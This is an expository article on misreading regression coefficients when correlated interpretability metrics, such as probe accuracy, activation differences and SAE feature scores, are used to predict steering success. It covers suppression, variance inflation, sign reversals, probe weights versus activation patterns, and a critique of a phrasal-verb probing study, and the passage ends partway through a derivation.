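# Misreading regression coefficients when comparing interpretability metrics as predictors of model behaviour

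## What does a regression coefficient measure when metrics are correlated?

Multiple linear regression predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of several others. It uses the weights, called coefficients, that bring the predictions as close as possible to the observed values. Researchers often rank predictors by their coefficients, treating the largest as the most important. This works if the predictors are uncorrelated. Otherwise, a useful predictor can have a coefficient near zero, or a negative one where researchers expected a positive one. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, is prone to this problem because many of its measurements are correlated.

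### The research setting

The data for comparing metrics form a table. Each row is one case, such as a model, an internal feature of a model, or a prompt. Several columns hold metrics, which are numbers computed for each case, and another holds the outcome, which is the behaviour the researchers want to predict.

Many of the metrics come from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is true, and its accuracy can serve as a metric. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and each feature can have its own metrics. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model does. Researchers often use how well steering worked as the outcome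 in the regression.

What counts as a row varies a lot between studies. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) used one row per model. They trained 108 small language models under different settings and compared the geometry of each one's final weight matrix with its performance. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses one row per SAE feature, with three metrics computed before any steering. The outcome is the logarithm of a steering threshold (features with a threshold of 3 or less count as steerable). In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) used one row per reasoning trace, with 180 traces for each of eight models. Their predictors include 28 measures of a trace's geometric shape, and their outcome is how closely the trace's steps match an expert's solution.

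Metrics computed from the same activations tend to correlate because they are often different summaries of the same numbers. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026) gives an example from vision models. It represents a concept, such as "smiling", as a direction in activation space and scores each image by how far it lies along that direction. One of its metrics, AUC, is the probability that an image with the concept scores higher than an image without it. Another, F1, measures how accurately the scores detect the concept once a cut-off turns them into yes or no. A direction that separates the images well will do well on both. In a regression of one metric on the other, AUC and F1 shared over 90% of their variance on a dataset of faces and over 60% on one of skin lesions. A third metric, the mean difference in activation, correlated so strongly with both that the paper omits it from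 its results.

The overlap varies between datasets and between sets of metrics, though. Two other metrics in that benchmark, one for how similar a concept's direction is to its nearest neighbour and one for how well detection survives the removal of another concept, correlate negatively on the face dataset and positively on a dataset of birds. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the reversal to the bird data having just two background concepts, land and water, which are nearly each other's inverse. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of SAEs for vision models, most pairs of evaluation metrics correlate no more than moderately, and the exceptions are the three pairs formed by sparsity, coherence and an out-of-distribution score. The correlations among the metrics therefore have to be checked for each table.

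### Correlations, coefficients and R²

Suppose metric A is a probe's accuracy at detecting a property, metric B is the difference in mean activation between inputs with and without that property, and the outcome is steering success. In this invented example, A correlates 0.50 with the outcome, B correlates 0.30 with it, and A and B correlate 0.80 with each other.

The figures 0.50 and 0.30 are zero-order correlations, which means each relates one metric to the outcome without adjusting for the others. A standardised coefficient (β) is the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one metric increases by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. When the regression contains only one metric, β equals the zero-order correlation and R² equals that correlation squared, so A alone explains 25% of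 the variance and B alone explains 9%.

If A and B were uncorrelated, each β would equal the zero-order correlation, and the two R² values would add up to 0.34. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) describes general agreement that plain correlations are the right way to rank uncorrelated predictors. When predictors are correlated, the squared correlations no longer add up to R², and there are many competing definitions of importance.

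### The two-metric formula

For two metrics, the standardised coefficients follow from the three correlations alone:

β_A = (r_Ay − r_By·r_AB) / (1 − r_AB²) = (0.50 − 0.30 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.64) = +0.72

β_B = (r_By − r_Ay·r_AB) / (1 − r_AB²) = (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.64) = −0.28

Here r_Ay and r_By are the zero-order correlations and r_AB is the correlation between the metrics. Multiplying each coefficient by its metric's zero-order correlation and adding the products gives R², which is 0.278. With more than two metrics, the coefficients are the inverse of the metrics' correlation matrix times the list of their zero-order correlations (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*).

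B's coefficient is negative because the numerator of its formula is negative. If B were linked to the outcome only through its overlap with A, its correlation with the outcome would be 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. The actual correlation is 0.30, so the part of B that does not overlap with A must be associated with slightly less of the behaviour. Dividing the difference of −0.10 by 0.36, the share of B's variance that A does not predict, gives the slope.

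The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, named after three economists, makes this exact. One can get B's coefficient in two steps:

1. Regress B on A and keep the residual, the part of B that A does not predict. In the example this is B − 0.8A.
2. Regress the outcome on that residual. The slope is B's coefficient in the full regression.

The theorem holds for any number of metrics, with "A" standing for all the others together, and it needs no assumptions about how the data arose. Wuensch (2013), in *Multiple R2 and Partial Correlation/Regression Coefficients*, checks it on student ratings of 50 university classes. He predicts each class's overall rating from five variables, including the instructor's teaching skill, which gets an unstandardised coefficient of 0.76324. He then takes teaching skill and the overall rating and removes the part of each that the other four variables predict. Regressing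 what remains of the overall rating on what remains of teaching skill gives the same slope, 0.76324.

In a sense, then, −0.28 is the coefficient for the part of metric B that A does not predict, rather than for B itself. This remainder has only 36% of B's variance and may mean something quite different from B. If A is probe accuracy and B is a difference in mean activation, the remainder is large for cases whose activation difference is bigger than their probe accuracy predicts. That might reflect the overall scale of the activations or a few extreme inputs, neither of which a researcher computes B to measure.

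The coefficient of −0.28 means that among cases equal on A, those one standard deviation higher on B show 0.28 standard deviations less of the behaviour. It does not mean that B on its own predicts less of the behaviour. Cases one standard deviation above the mean on B are, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on A. The regression's average prediction for them is therefore 0.72 × 0.8 − 0.28 = +0.30, which equals B's zero-order correlation with the behaviour. Someone who knows only that a case is high on B should expect more of the behaviour.

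The structure coefficient, which is the correlation between a metric and the regression's predictions, also shows this. For B it is +0.57, despite the negative β. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* repeats earlier advice to report structure coefficients or plain correlations alongside β weights, since a researcher who looks at only one kind of number can easily dismiss a predictor that is closely related to the outcome.

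When two metrics are correlated, one can have a negative coefficient even though both correlate positively with the outcome. In *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?*, Allison (2022) gives an example in which two predictors correlate 0.40 and 0.20 with the outcome and 0.60 with each other. Their coefficients are about +0.44 and −0.06. The first coefficient also exceeds its predictor's zero-order correlation. Allison, who teaches regression, recalls first telling a lecturer that this could not happen when all three correlations are positive.

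The coefficient also depends on which cases are in the table. If the zero-order correlations stay at 0.50 and 0.30 but A and B correlate only 0.20, as they might in another family of models, B's coefficient becomes +0.21. B on its own predicts the outcome exactly as well as before, but its coefficient changes because its overlap with A has changed. The coefficient's sign depends on whether r_By is larger than r_Ay × r_AB.

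### The variance inflation factor

Collinearity is correlation among the metrics that is strong enough to make their separate coefficients hard to estimate. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor (VIF). The VIF for B is 1/(1 − R²), where R² comes from regressing B on all the other metrics. In the running example, this is 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8, and A has the same VIF because there are only two metrics.

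Sharma and colleagues show that, for a given set of metric values, the sampling variance of a standardised coefficient is the outcome's unexplained variance divided by the number of rows, times the VIF. A VIF of 2.8 makes the variance 2.8 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated metrics, and the standard error about 1.7 times as large. With 100 rows, B's coefficient of −0.28 would have a standard error of roughly 0.14, so a second sample of that size could easily give −0.10 or −0.45. With 1,000 rows, the standard error falls to about 0.045.

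A common rule of thumb is that a VIF above 10 indicates severe collinearity, so 2.8 is unremarkable. In a dataset of superconducting materials, Sharma and colleagues found that a weighted mean of atomic radius had a VIF of around 10,000. The other features could reproduce it almost perfectly, yet it had one of the largest coefficients in the regression. If a metric is an exact linear combination of others, its VIF is infinite and the regression has no unique solution. Tan and colleagues found their 28 shape features so collinear that they first grouped them into clusters and then used one representative of each.

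A low VIF does not make it safe to read a coefficient as a zero-order correlation, because the VIF is computed from the metrics alone, without the outcome. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (2026) reports a pair of predictors with a VIF of only 1.10 in which one coefficient has the opposite sign to that predictor's own relationship with the outcome. More data does not help either. In the running example, a larger sample would narrow the uncertainty around −0.28 but would not move the estimate towards +0.30.

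### Three meanings of "this metric matters"

When a paper reports that a metric matters for some behaviour, it could mean that the metric predicts the behaviour on its own, that it improves prediction when added to the other metrics, or that changing the property it measures would change the behaviour. People easily confuse these claims, I suspect because all three are equivalent when predictors are uncorrelated and cause the outcome directly.

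For A and B, the regression gives these answers to the questions about prediction:

| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order correlation | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| R² when used alone | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| Standardised coefficient | +0.72 | −0.28 |
| Rise in R² when added to the other metric | 0.188 | 0.028 |

On its own, B is a modest positive predictor. Added to A, it contributes almost nothing, and its coefficient is negative. Which result is useful depends on the decision. A team that can compute only one metric needs the R² of each metric alone. A team that already has A and is deciding whether to add B needs the resulting rise in R², known as B's unique contribution. The unique contributions of A and B add up to 0.216 of the total R² of 0.278. Either metric could supply the remaining 0.062, and dominance analysis is one way to divide it between them. *Look Before You Steer* covers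 both decisions, with a rank correlation between each metric and the steering threshold and a test of how much worse the prediction gets when one metric is left out.

Neither kind of number measures how changing the property behind B would affect the behaviour. Two hypothetical causal explanations produce the same correlations as the example. In the first, the property behind A increases the behaviour and the property behind B reduces it, with effects of 0.72 and −0.28. In the second, neither property has any effect. A only tracks model size, which also raises B and the behaviour, while a certain kind of fine-tuning raises B and slightly reduces the behaviour. Increasing the property behind B would reduce the behaviour in the first case and do nothing in the second, but the data, and so the regression, would be identical.

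Something close to the second story has happened in practice. Earlier work on Pythia, a family of language models, had linked a drop in performance late in training to low effective rank, which means that the model's final weight matrix concentrates on few directions. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model that matched the smallest Pythia configuration except in how it arranges its attention layers, and saw neither the drop in performance nor the collapse in rank. When they then trained it on less data with a smaller batch size, the effective rank fell substantially, but performance still did not degrade. Across their models, batch size and weight decay strongly influenced effective rank and also affected performance. The experiment shows that low rank is not enough to cause the degradation, but it does not rule out every effect of rank, because they varied training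 settings and not rank by itself.

Steering is a more direct test because it intervenes on the model. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The probe classified a concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but adding the concept's direction at early layers did not change the probability of the target word. Another metric predicted steering much better. To compute it, Billa applied the model's output matrix to its intermediate activations and counted how often the correct word ranked first. Across 24 concepts, the peak value of this metric had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect, depending on the model, although part of that correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both. Billa's explanation is that a probe can use any direction that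 separates the examples, whereas steering works only if the direction lines up with the words that the model can output.

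## When does a coefficient point the opposite way from its metric's correlation?

In the running example, metric B has a correlation of +0.30 with steering success but a coefficient of −0.28. With two metrics, a single inequality between the correlations determines whether the sign flips.

### The condition for a sign flip

Score both metrics so that each correlates positively with the outcome, multiplying a metric by −1 if necessary, and let A be the one with the stronger correlation. B's coefficient is negative when r_By is smaller than r_Ay × r_AB, or equivalently when

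r_AB > r_By / r_Ay

Here the ratio of B's correlation with the outcome to A's is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. The correlation between the two metrics is 0.80, which is higher than that ratio, so B's coefficient is negative even though B's correlation with the outcome is positive. A's coefficient cannot be negative, because the correlation between the metrics would have to exceed 0.50/0.30, which is more than 1. Allison points out that when the correlation between the metrics exceeds the first ratio, A's coefficient is also larger than A's own correlation with the outcome, as 0.72 is larger than 0.50 here.

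The table keeps the correlations with the outcome at 0.50 and 0.30 and varies only the correlation between the metrics.

| r_AB | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | R² | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | +0.74 | +0.60 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.30 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| 0.30 | +0.45 | +0.16 | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| 0.60 | +0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 | +0.72 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | +1.21 | −0.79 | 0.37 | 5.3 |

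B's coefficient is exactly zero at 0.60. Above that it is negative, and it grows quickly in size.

The flip starts at a VIF of about 1.6, well below the usual cut-offs of 5 and 10. A VIF below 5 rules out a flip only if the weaker metric's correlation with the outcome is at least 89% of the stronger one's, and a VIF below 10 only if it is at least 95%. The more unequal these two correlations are, the less the metrics need to overlap for a flip to occur. *Reading Multiple Regression from an Ellipsoid Inscribed in the Unit Hypercube* (2026) uses an example in which two predictors correlate 0.7 and 0.2 with the outcome and 0.8 with each other, which gives coefficients of +1.5 and −1.0. Flips are rarer when the predictors overlap little, but the coefficient of a weak enough predictor can still flip.

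With more than two metrics, B's coefficient is negative if the best linear prediction of B from all the others has a larger covariance with the outcome than B has. Checking the metrics in pairs can miss this. Suppose two other metrics are uncorrelated with each other, and each correlates 0.40 with the outcome and 0.50 with B, while B correlates 0.30 with the outcome. B's coefficient is +0.13 in a regression with either one of them and −0.20 in a regression with both, where B's VIF is only 2.

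Dropping one metric from a regression can reverse the sign of another's coefficient only if the dropped metric has the larger t-statistic (coefficient divided by its standard error) in absolute value. The metric with the largest absolute t-statistic therefore keeps its sign when any one other metric is dropped. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) credits Leamer (1975) as the first to give a necessary condition for such a reversal, which is the one stated here.

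### Three forms of suppression

Suppression occurs when including another metric in the regression makes a metric's coefficient larger than its zero-order correlation, or opposite in sign. It has three common forms, and only some of them reverse the sign.

In classical suppression, one metric has no correlation with the outcome. If A correlates 0.50 with the outcome, B correlates 0 with it, and A and B correlate 0.60 with each other, the coefficients are +0.78 for A and −0.47 for B. R² rises from 0.25 with A alone to 0.39 with both. A researcher who ranked the metrics by coefficient would report B as a sizeable negative predictor. This is not a sign reversal, since a correlation of zero has no sign.

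The running example is net suppression, sometimes called negative suppression. Both metrics correlate positively with the outcome, but the weaker one gets a negative coefficient. R² rises only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.28.

In reciprocal suppression, both metrics help predict the behaviour and they correlate negatively with each other, as in the first row of the table. Both coefficients keep their signs but are larger than the corresponding correlations, and R² is 0.55, well above 0.34, the sum of the two squared correlations. Thompson and Levine, in *Examples of Easily Explainable Suppressor Variables in Multiple Regression Research*, found this pattern in 55 elementary schools from two districts. The share of pupils from low-income families correlated −0.574 with mathematics scores. When they added a variable for the district, the coefficient for that share was −0.874, and R² rose from 0.329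 to 0.625. The district with more poverty also had higher scores, which partly hid the strong link between poverty and scores within each district.

Statisticians have never agreed on one definition of suppression. *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) traces the idea to Horst, who noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with the outcome can still improve prediction through its correlation with other predictors. He called such variables suppressors because they suppress irrelevant variance in the other predictors. Darlington (1968), as cited in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression* (Friedman and Wall, 2005), defined a suppressor as a variable with a negative standardised coefficient when no predictor correlates negatively with the outcome.

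Two later definitions compare sizes instead of signs. *Suppression Situations in Multiple Linear Regression* (Shieh, 2006) compares the two. Under Conger's (1974) definition, suppression occurs when a standardised coefficient is larger in absolute value than the zero-order correlation. Under Velicer's (1978), it occurs when adding a predictor raises R² by more than that predictor explains alone. Applying both definitions to the three examples gives the following results.

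| Definition | Classical | Net (running example) | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horst | Yes | No | No |
| Darlington | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Velicer | Yes | No | Yes |

Friedman and Wall hold the two correlations with the outcome fixed, let the correlation between the predictors vary, and divide its range into regions. *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022), a paper on software that simulates these situations, gives the boundaries in terms of γ, the ratio r_By/r_Ay. The region from 0 to γ is "redundancy", where neither coefficient exceeds its correlation. The region from γ to 2γ/(1 + γ²) is "suppression", where the weaker predictor's coefficient has the opposite sign to its correlation. Beyond that, and wherever r_AB is negative, is "enhancement", where R² exceeds the sum of the squared correlations. For the running example the boundaries are 0.60 and 0.88, so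 a correlation of 0.80 between the predictors falls under suppression.

Shieh sees practical advantages in Velicer's definition, including that it is stated in terms of explained variance and extends easily to many predictors. But the definition doesn't cover the running example, in which a metric's coefficient has the opposite sign from its correlation while R² looks normal. Darlington's definition is the most useful of the four for someone worried about signs.

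Automatic variable selection can also hide a sign flip. Shieh shows that the conditions for suppression differ from those of the significance test that stepwise procedures use to add or drop predictors. With 100 cases in the running example, B's t-statistic would be about −1.9, just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Forward selection would pick A, leave B out and report a coefficient of 0.50 for A, so B's negative coefficient would go unreported.

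### Signal and nuisance

A metric unrelated to the outcome can improve prediction by measuring the noise in another metric. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* with two measurements, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is unrelated noise. The outcome is s, so x₂ by itself predicts no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so the best predictor gives x₁ and x₂ weights of equal size and opposite sign.

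Suppose the outcome is s and the predictors are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s and d are independent and have equal variance. Then x₁ alone explains half the variance of the outcome, and x₁ and x₂ together explain all of it, with standardised coefficients of +1.41 and −1.00. In a table of interpretability metrics, s might be how well a feature's direction lines up with the model's output, and d the overall scale of the activations. If metric A mixed the two and metric B measured only scale, B would get a large negative coefficient because subtracting B removes scale from A. Scale has no effect on steering in this example, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the coefficient that large activations hinder steering.

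Net suppression can arise in the same way. If the second measurement contains a little of the signal, so that x₂ = d + 0.3s, it correlates +0.29 with the outcome. The best predictor is (x₁ − x₂)/0.7, which still equals s exactly, so x₂ has a weight of −1.43 despite its positive correlation. In this setup, x₂ gets a negative coefficient whenever it contains more nuisance relative to signal than x₁ does, even if it also contains some signal.

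Whether it is an error to credit x₂ depends on the definition of importance. Wilming and colleagues tentatively propose that a feature is important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. x₂ has no importance by that definition, but it has a lot if importance means unique contribution, because removing it lowers R² from 1 to 0.5. Such a metric is worth keeping when the goal is the best forecast of steering success, but its coefficient is misleading when read as evidence about what the metric measures. As *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes, manipulating a suppressor can have no effect on the target in the real world, even though it changes the model's output.

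Switching to another popular importance measure does not necessarily help. Wilming and colleagues derive the values of several such measures for a two-feature problem in which the second feature is a pure suppressor. Whenever the features' noise is correlated, the error rises both when the suppressor's values are shuffled (permutation importance) and when its weight is set to zero. Partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies, also slope for the suppressor.

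Non-linear models have the same problem. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with two signals and one nuisance. The label depends on whether the signals have the same sign, and the third input contains only the nuisance. Three standard explanation methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients) all gave that input substantial importance. This matters for anyone who replaces the linear regression with a more flexible model and ranks the metrics by their SHAP values.

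### Reading a linear probe's weights

A linear probe is like a regression whose predictors are thousands of correlated activations instead of metrics, so its weights can be misread in the same way. A large weight on a dimension may mean that the dimension carries the concept, or that it helps cancel noise in other dimensions that carry the concept.

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and drew maps of the weights. In 2014, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed converting the weights into an activation pattern. For a probe with weights w and output ŷ = w·x, the pattern is

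a = Cov(x) w / Var(ŷ)

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one input and the probe's output, divided by the output's variance. In the signal-and-nuisance example, the weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). The weights describe how to extract the signal from the inputs, and the pattern describes how the inputs change as the signal changes.

A metric's structure coefficient is its correlation with the regression's prediction. In an ordinary least-squares regression, it equals the metric's zero-order correlation divided by R, the square root of R². In the running example R is 0.527, which gives 0.95 for A and 0.57 for B. A structure coefficient therefore always has the same sign as the plain correlation, and structure coefficients rank metrics in the same order as the correlations do. They don't account for overlap between metrics, so a metric that merely duplicates another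 would score just as high.

In language models, a probe's weights and its activation pattern can point in very different directions. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) inserted hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer directly, then trained probes to predict which insertions would produce the correct answer. For 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models, they compared the probe's weights, its activation pattern, and the difference between the average hidden states of successful and failed insertions. The pattern and the difference in averages were almost identical, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The weights had a median cosine similarity with the pattern of only 0.30 for LLaMA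 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees.

The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on different subsets of the questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity between those versions was 0.99 for the patterns, but for the weights it was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built their steering directions from averages instead of probe weights.

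*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses both kinds of direction. To trace how a concept arises inside a model, it takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, on the grounds that this direction has a stronger causal link to the model's outputs than the weights of a logistic-regression probe. To measure classification accuracy, it multiplies that difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which restores the noise cancellation. Using each direction this way seems right, since cancelling noise helps a classifier but can point a steering vector in an irrelevant direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) likewise reports that probes trained without a penalty on large weights favour features that fail when researchers intervene on them.

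*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that an activation pattern depends on a probe's weights only through the probe's predictions. Two probes that make the same predictions from different inputs therefore have the same pattern. The pattern shows which inputs vary with the prediction, but not which ones the probe relies on. A large entry in the pattern also doesn't establish that changing that input would change the model's behaviour.

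### Real flips and sampling accidents

The correlations so far have been exact, but in practice researchers estimate them from a limited number of cases, so an estimated coefficient can have a different sign from the true one. The table gives approximate figures for two situations. In the first, the running example's correlations hold in the population, so B's true coefficient is −0.28. In the second, B correlates 0.45 with the outcome instead of 0.30, so its true coefficient is +0.14.

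| Cases | Standard error of B's coefficient (running example) | Chance of a positive estimate when the truth is −0.28 | Chance of a negative estimate when the truth is +0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.27 | 15% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 3% | 17% |
| 300 | 0.08 | under 0.1% | 5% |

With 30 cases, an estimate of −0.28 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.84 to +0.28, so it is weak evidence about the coefficient's sign. Tables of metrics are often small. Billa's comparison of steering predictors had 24 concepts, and Kulkarni and colleagues had 108 models. With 300 cases, a coefficient of −0.28 would almost certainly reflect a real sign flip.

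Sampling error can also make the sign of the zero-order correlation uncertain. With 30 cases, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.60. If the true correlation is near zero, an apparent flip may not be a real reversal, which is why *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* treats crossing the threshold only as a warning of possible suppression.

Nazifi and Fadishei's calculations show how much the evidence for a sign flip can vary with how strongly the predictors correlate with each other. In their example, two predictors correlate −0.6 and −0.5 with the outcome in a sample of 25. When the correlation between the predictors is 0.90, the weaker one's coefficient is +0.21 with a standard error of 0.39, which is no evidence of a flip. When it is 0.99, the coefficient is +4.72 with a standard error of 0.67, and R² is 0.80.

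There is a reason to distrust the second result. The two predictors are nearly the same, so the whole improvement in fit comes from the small difference between them. The usual standard error is calculated as if the predictors' values were exact, but a probe's accuracy on a finite test set is an estimate, and a little noise in each metric can be larger than that difference. Christensen makes this point geometrically in *Comment by Christensen and Reply*, a response to Friedman and Wall. Small errors in two nearly identical predictors can make their difference point in almost any direction, including one that happens to line up with the outcome. He knows of no way to tell a chance alignment from a real relationship without collecting more data.

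Nazifi and Fadishei go further and argue that R² in such cases wrongly includes part of the correlation between the predictors. Christensen's diagnosis is better, because in the signal-and-nuisance example x₁ − x₂ recovers the outcome perfectly, so the R² of 1 is correct. With real metrics, the same difference might not predict anything in a new sample. One can test this directly by recomputing the metrics on fresh inputs, or for new models, and checking whether the coefficient keeps its sign and the regression still fits well.

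Thompson and Levine also warn that signs of suppression are often misleading because of small samples or highly correlated predictors, and they recommend plotting the data. In one of their examples, which covers 78 nations, the standardised coefficient linking education spending to life expectancy rose from 0.36 to 0.46 when they added military spending to the regression. When they split the nations by military spending, the correlation between education spending and life expectancy was 0.62 in the 42 low spenders and 0.02 in the 36 high spenders, so a single coefficient of 0.46 describes neither group. The same could happen if a metric predicted steering in one family of models but not in another, and a scatterplot with the families in different colours would show the difference.

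## How should a reversed sign be read in a real probing study?

*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, a 2026 paper by Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, reports a coefficient that changes sign when a second predictor is added to the regression, along with most of the correlations needed to check the explanation. The two predictors are corpus statistics about phrases rather than interpretability metrics, but the inference problem is the same.

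### The phrasal-verb study

Linguists disagree about whether people store a common phrase such as "pick up" as a unit or assemble it from its parts each time. Houghton and colleagues looked for signs of storage in language models. They trained linear probes to recognise "up" from a model's hidden states, then applied them to "up" in verb+up phrases. The probe's score is a logit (the log of the odds it assigns to "up"). A low score means that "up" inside the phrase doesn't look much like "up" elsewhere, which they take as evidence that the model represents the phrase as a whole.

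The study used two kinds of probe. The preposition probe learned from 1,000 sentences in which "up" is a preposition. The subword probe also learned from "up" inside longer words such as "update", so that it would respond to the letters regardless of their meaning. For speech, the extra examples were words containing the sound, such as "couple".

The models were OLMo-3 7B, three "BabyLMs" of 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and Whisper-small, a speech recogniser whose encoder processes the audio and whose decoder writes the transcript. Houghton and colleagues trained the BabyLMs themselves, all on the same 150 million tokens.

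Frequency is the log of the phrase's count in a corpus. Predictability is the log of the number of times the verb is followed by "up" divided by the number of times it is not. The two overlap only modestly:

| Models | Phrases | Correlation between predictors | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 4,081 | 0.34 | 1.13 |
| BabyLMs | 1,039 | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| Whisper | 1,460 | 0.31 | 1.10 |

The joint regression predicts the probe's score at the final layer from frequency, predictability and their interaction, with a separate intercept for each phrase. For Whisper, it also includes how long "up" lasts in the recording. The predictors are in standard deviations and the outcome is in logits, so a coefficient of −0.5 means the score falls by half a logit for each standard deviation increase in the predictor.

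With the preposition probe, both coefficients were negative in all four text models and in Whisper's decoder. More frequent phrases and more predictable phrases each had lower scores, as the storage hypothesis predicts.

### Frequency in the Whisper decoder

The exception was the subword probe applied to Whisper's decoder. Houghton and colleagues fitted the joint model and a separate model for each predictor, still controlling for duration. Brackets give 95% credible intervals.

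| Predictor | Coefficient alone | Coefficient in the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −0.09 [−0.18, 0.01] | +0.05 [−0.11, 0.22] |
| Predictability | −0.40 [−0.48, −0.31] | −0.78 [−0.95, −0.60] |

Houghton and colleagues attribute frequency's sign change to suppression. On their account, frequency has a negative effect, but its overlap with predictability hides that effect in the joint model, so the subword result agrees with the rest of the paper. They also consider the rival account, in which frequency looks negative on its own only because frequent phrases tend to be predictable, and the joint model shows the true relationship. They reply that the predictors are about equally correlated in every condition, so the correlation cannot by itself explain why the sign changes in this one. They argue that the effect is suppression because the single-predictor and joint models disagree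 only in this condition.

The evidence for a reversal is weak because both 95% intervals for frequency include zero. Neither coefficient therefore meets Houghton and colleagues' criterion for a meaningful effect. The coefficient has a 95.8% probability of being negative in the single-predictor model and a 74.1% probability of being positive in the joint model. Taken at face value, those figures give a probability of between 70% and 74% that both signs are right.

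They checked whether the sign depends on the form of the regression by starting with a two-predictor model and adding the interaction and the phrase intercepts step by step. Frequency's coefficient stayed positive throughout, so the positive sign is unlikely to come from one modelling choice. But every version uses the same phrases and recordings, so the check gives little evidence about the sign in a new sample.

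The shift between the two coefficients is better supported than the reversal. In standardised units, the correlations in the paper give frequency a coefficient of −0.022 alone and +0.019 beside predictability. The two are linked by an identity:

coefficient alone = coefficient in the joint model + (predictability's coefficient × correlation between the predictors)

−0.022 = 0.019 + (−0.135 × 0.306)

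The product is −0.041, and both of its factors are well estimated, so adding predictability does move frequency's coefficient upwards. It's much less certain that the coefficient changes sign, because it is close to zero both before and after. Frequency alone explains 0.05% of the variance in the score, and adding it to predictability raises R² by about 0.03 percentage points.

The probe was also least accurate at the decoder's final layer, where it scored 84.1% on words containing "up" that it had not seen in training. But random error in the probe's score would shrink its correlations with predictability and frequency by the same proportion and leave the sign of each regression coefficient unchanged. From the preposition probe to the subword probe, predictability's correlation weakened by a third, from −0.193 to −0.129, while frequency's weakened by nearly three-quarters, from −0.079 to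 −0.022. Something other than random error in the probe would have to explain this difference, possibly sampling variation.

### What comparing the two models can establish

Fitting each predictor alone and then together is a useful diagnostic because it shows how much a coefficient depends on the other predictor, which a VIF cannot show. But it can't distinguish between the two accounts of the Whisper result, so the reply to the rival account fails. Both accounts predict that the separate and joint coefficients will differ. By the identity above, the coefficients must differ whenever the predictors are correlated and the other predictor has a non-zero coefficient.

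If frequency were related to the score only through its overlap with predictability, its correlation with the score would be −0.129 × 0.306 = −0.039. The observed correlation is −0.022, which is slightly less negative, so the overlap is more than enough to account for it. There is no sign of a further negative association that the joint model fails to show.

Houghton and colleagues also interpret their coefficients inconsistently. In their main analysis, they justify the joint model by saying that each coefficient reflects an effect "above and beyond the other". By that standard, the decoder's subword result shows no detectable effect of frequency beyond predictability. For this condition, however, they let the single-predictor estimate override the joint one. Either standard is defensible, but the same one should apply to every condition.

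Both coefficients can be meaningful, and their interpretation depends on how frequency and predictability are causally related. If repeated use of a phrase makes it more predictable, and predictability changes how the model represents it, then predictability is a mediator, a step on the causal path from frequency to the score. Under suitable assumptions, the coefficient from a regression on frequency alone would then estimate frequency's total effect. If instead a third property, such as having an idiomatic meaning, makes phrases both frequent and predictable, frequency's coefficient from the regression with both predictors may be closer to the causal effect. As *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* points out, a change of sign when a variable is added does not show that the variable is a confounder.

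The way the predictors are defined makes this more than a general caution. Let F be the log count of the phrase and N the log count of the verb without "up". Predictability is then P = F − N. With b_F and b_P as the coefficients in raw log units, and leaving the interaction aside,

b_F·F + b_P·P = b_F·N + (b_F + b_P)·P

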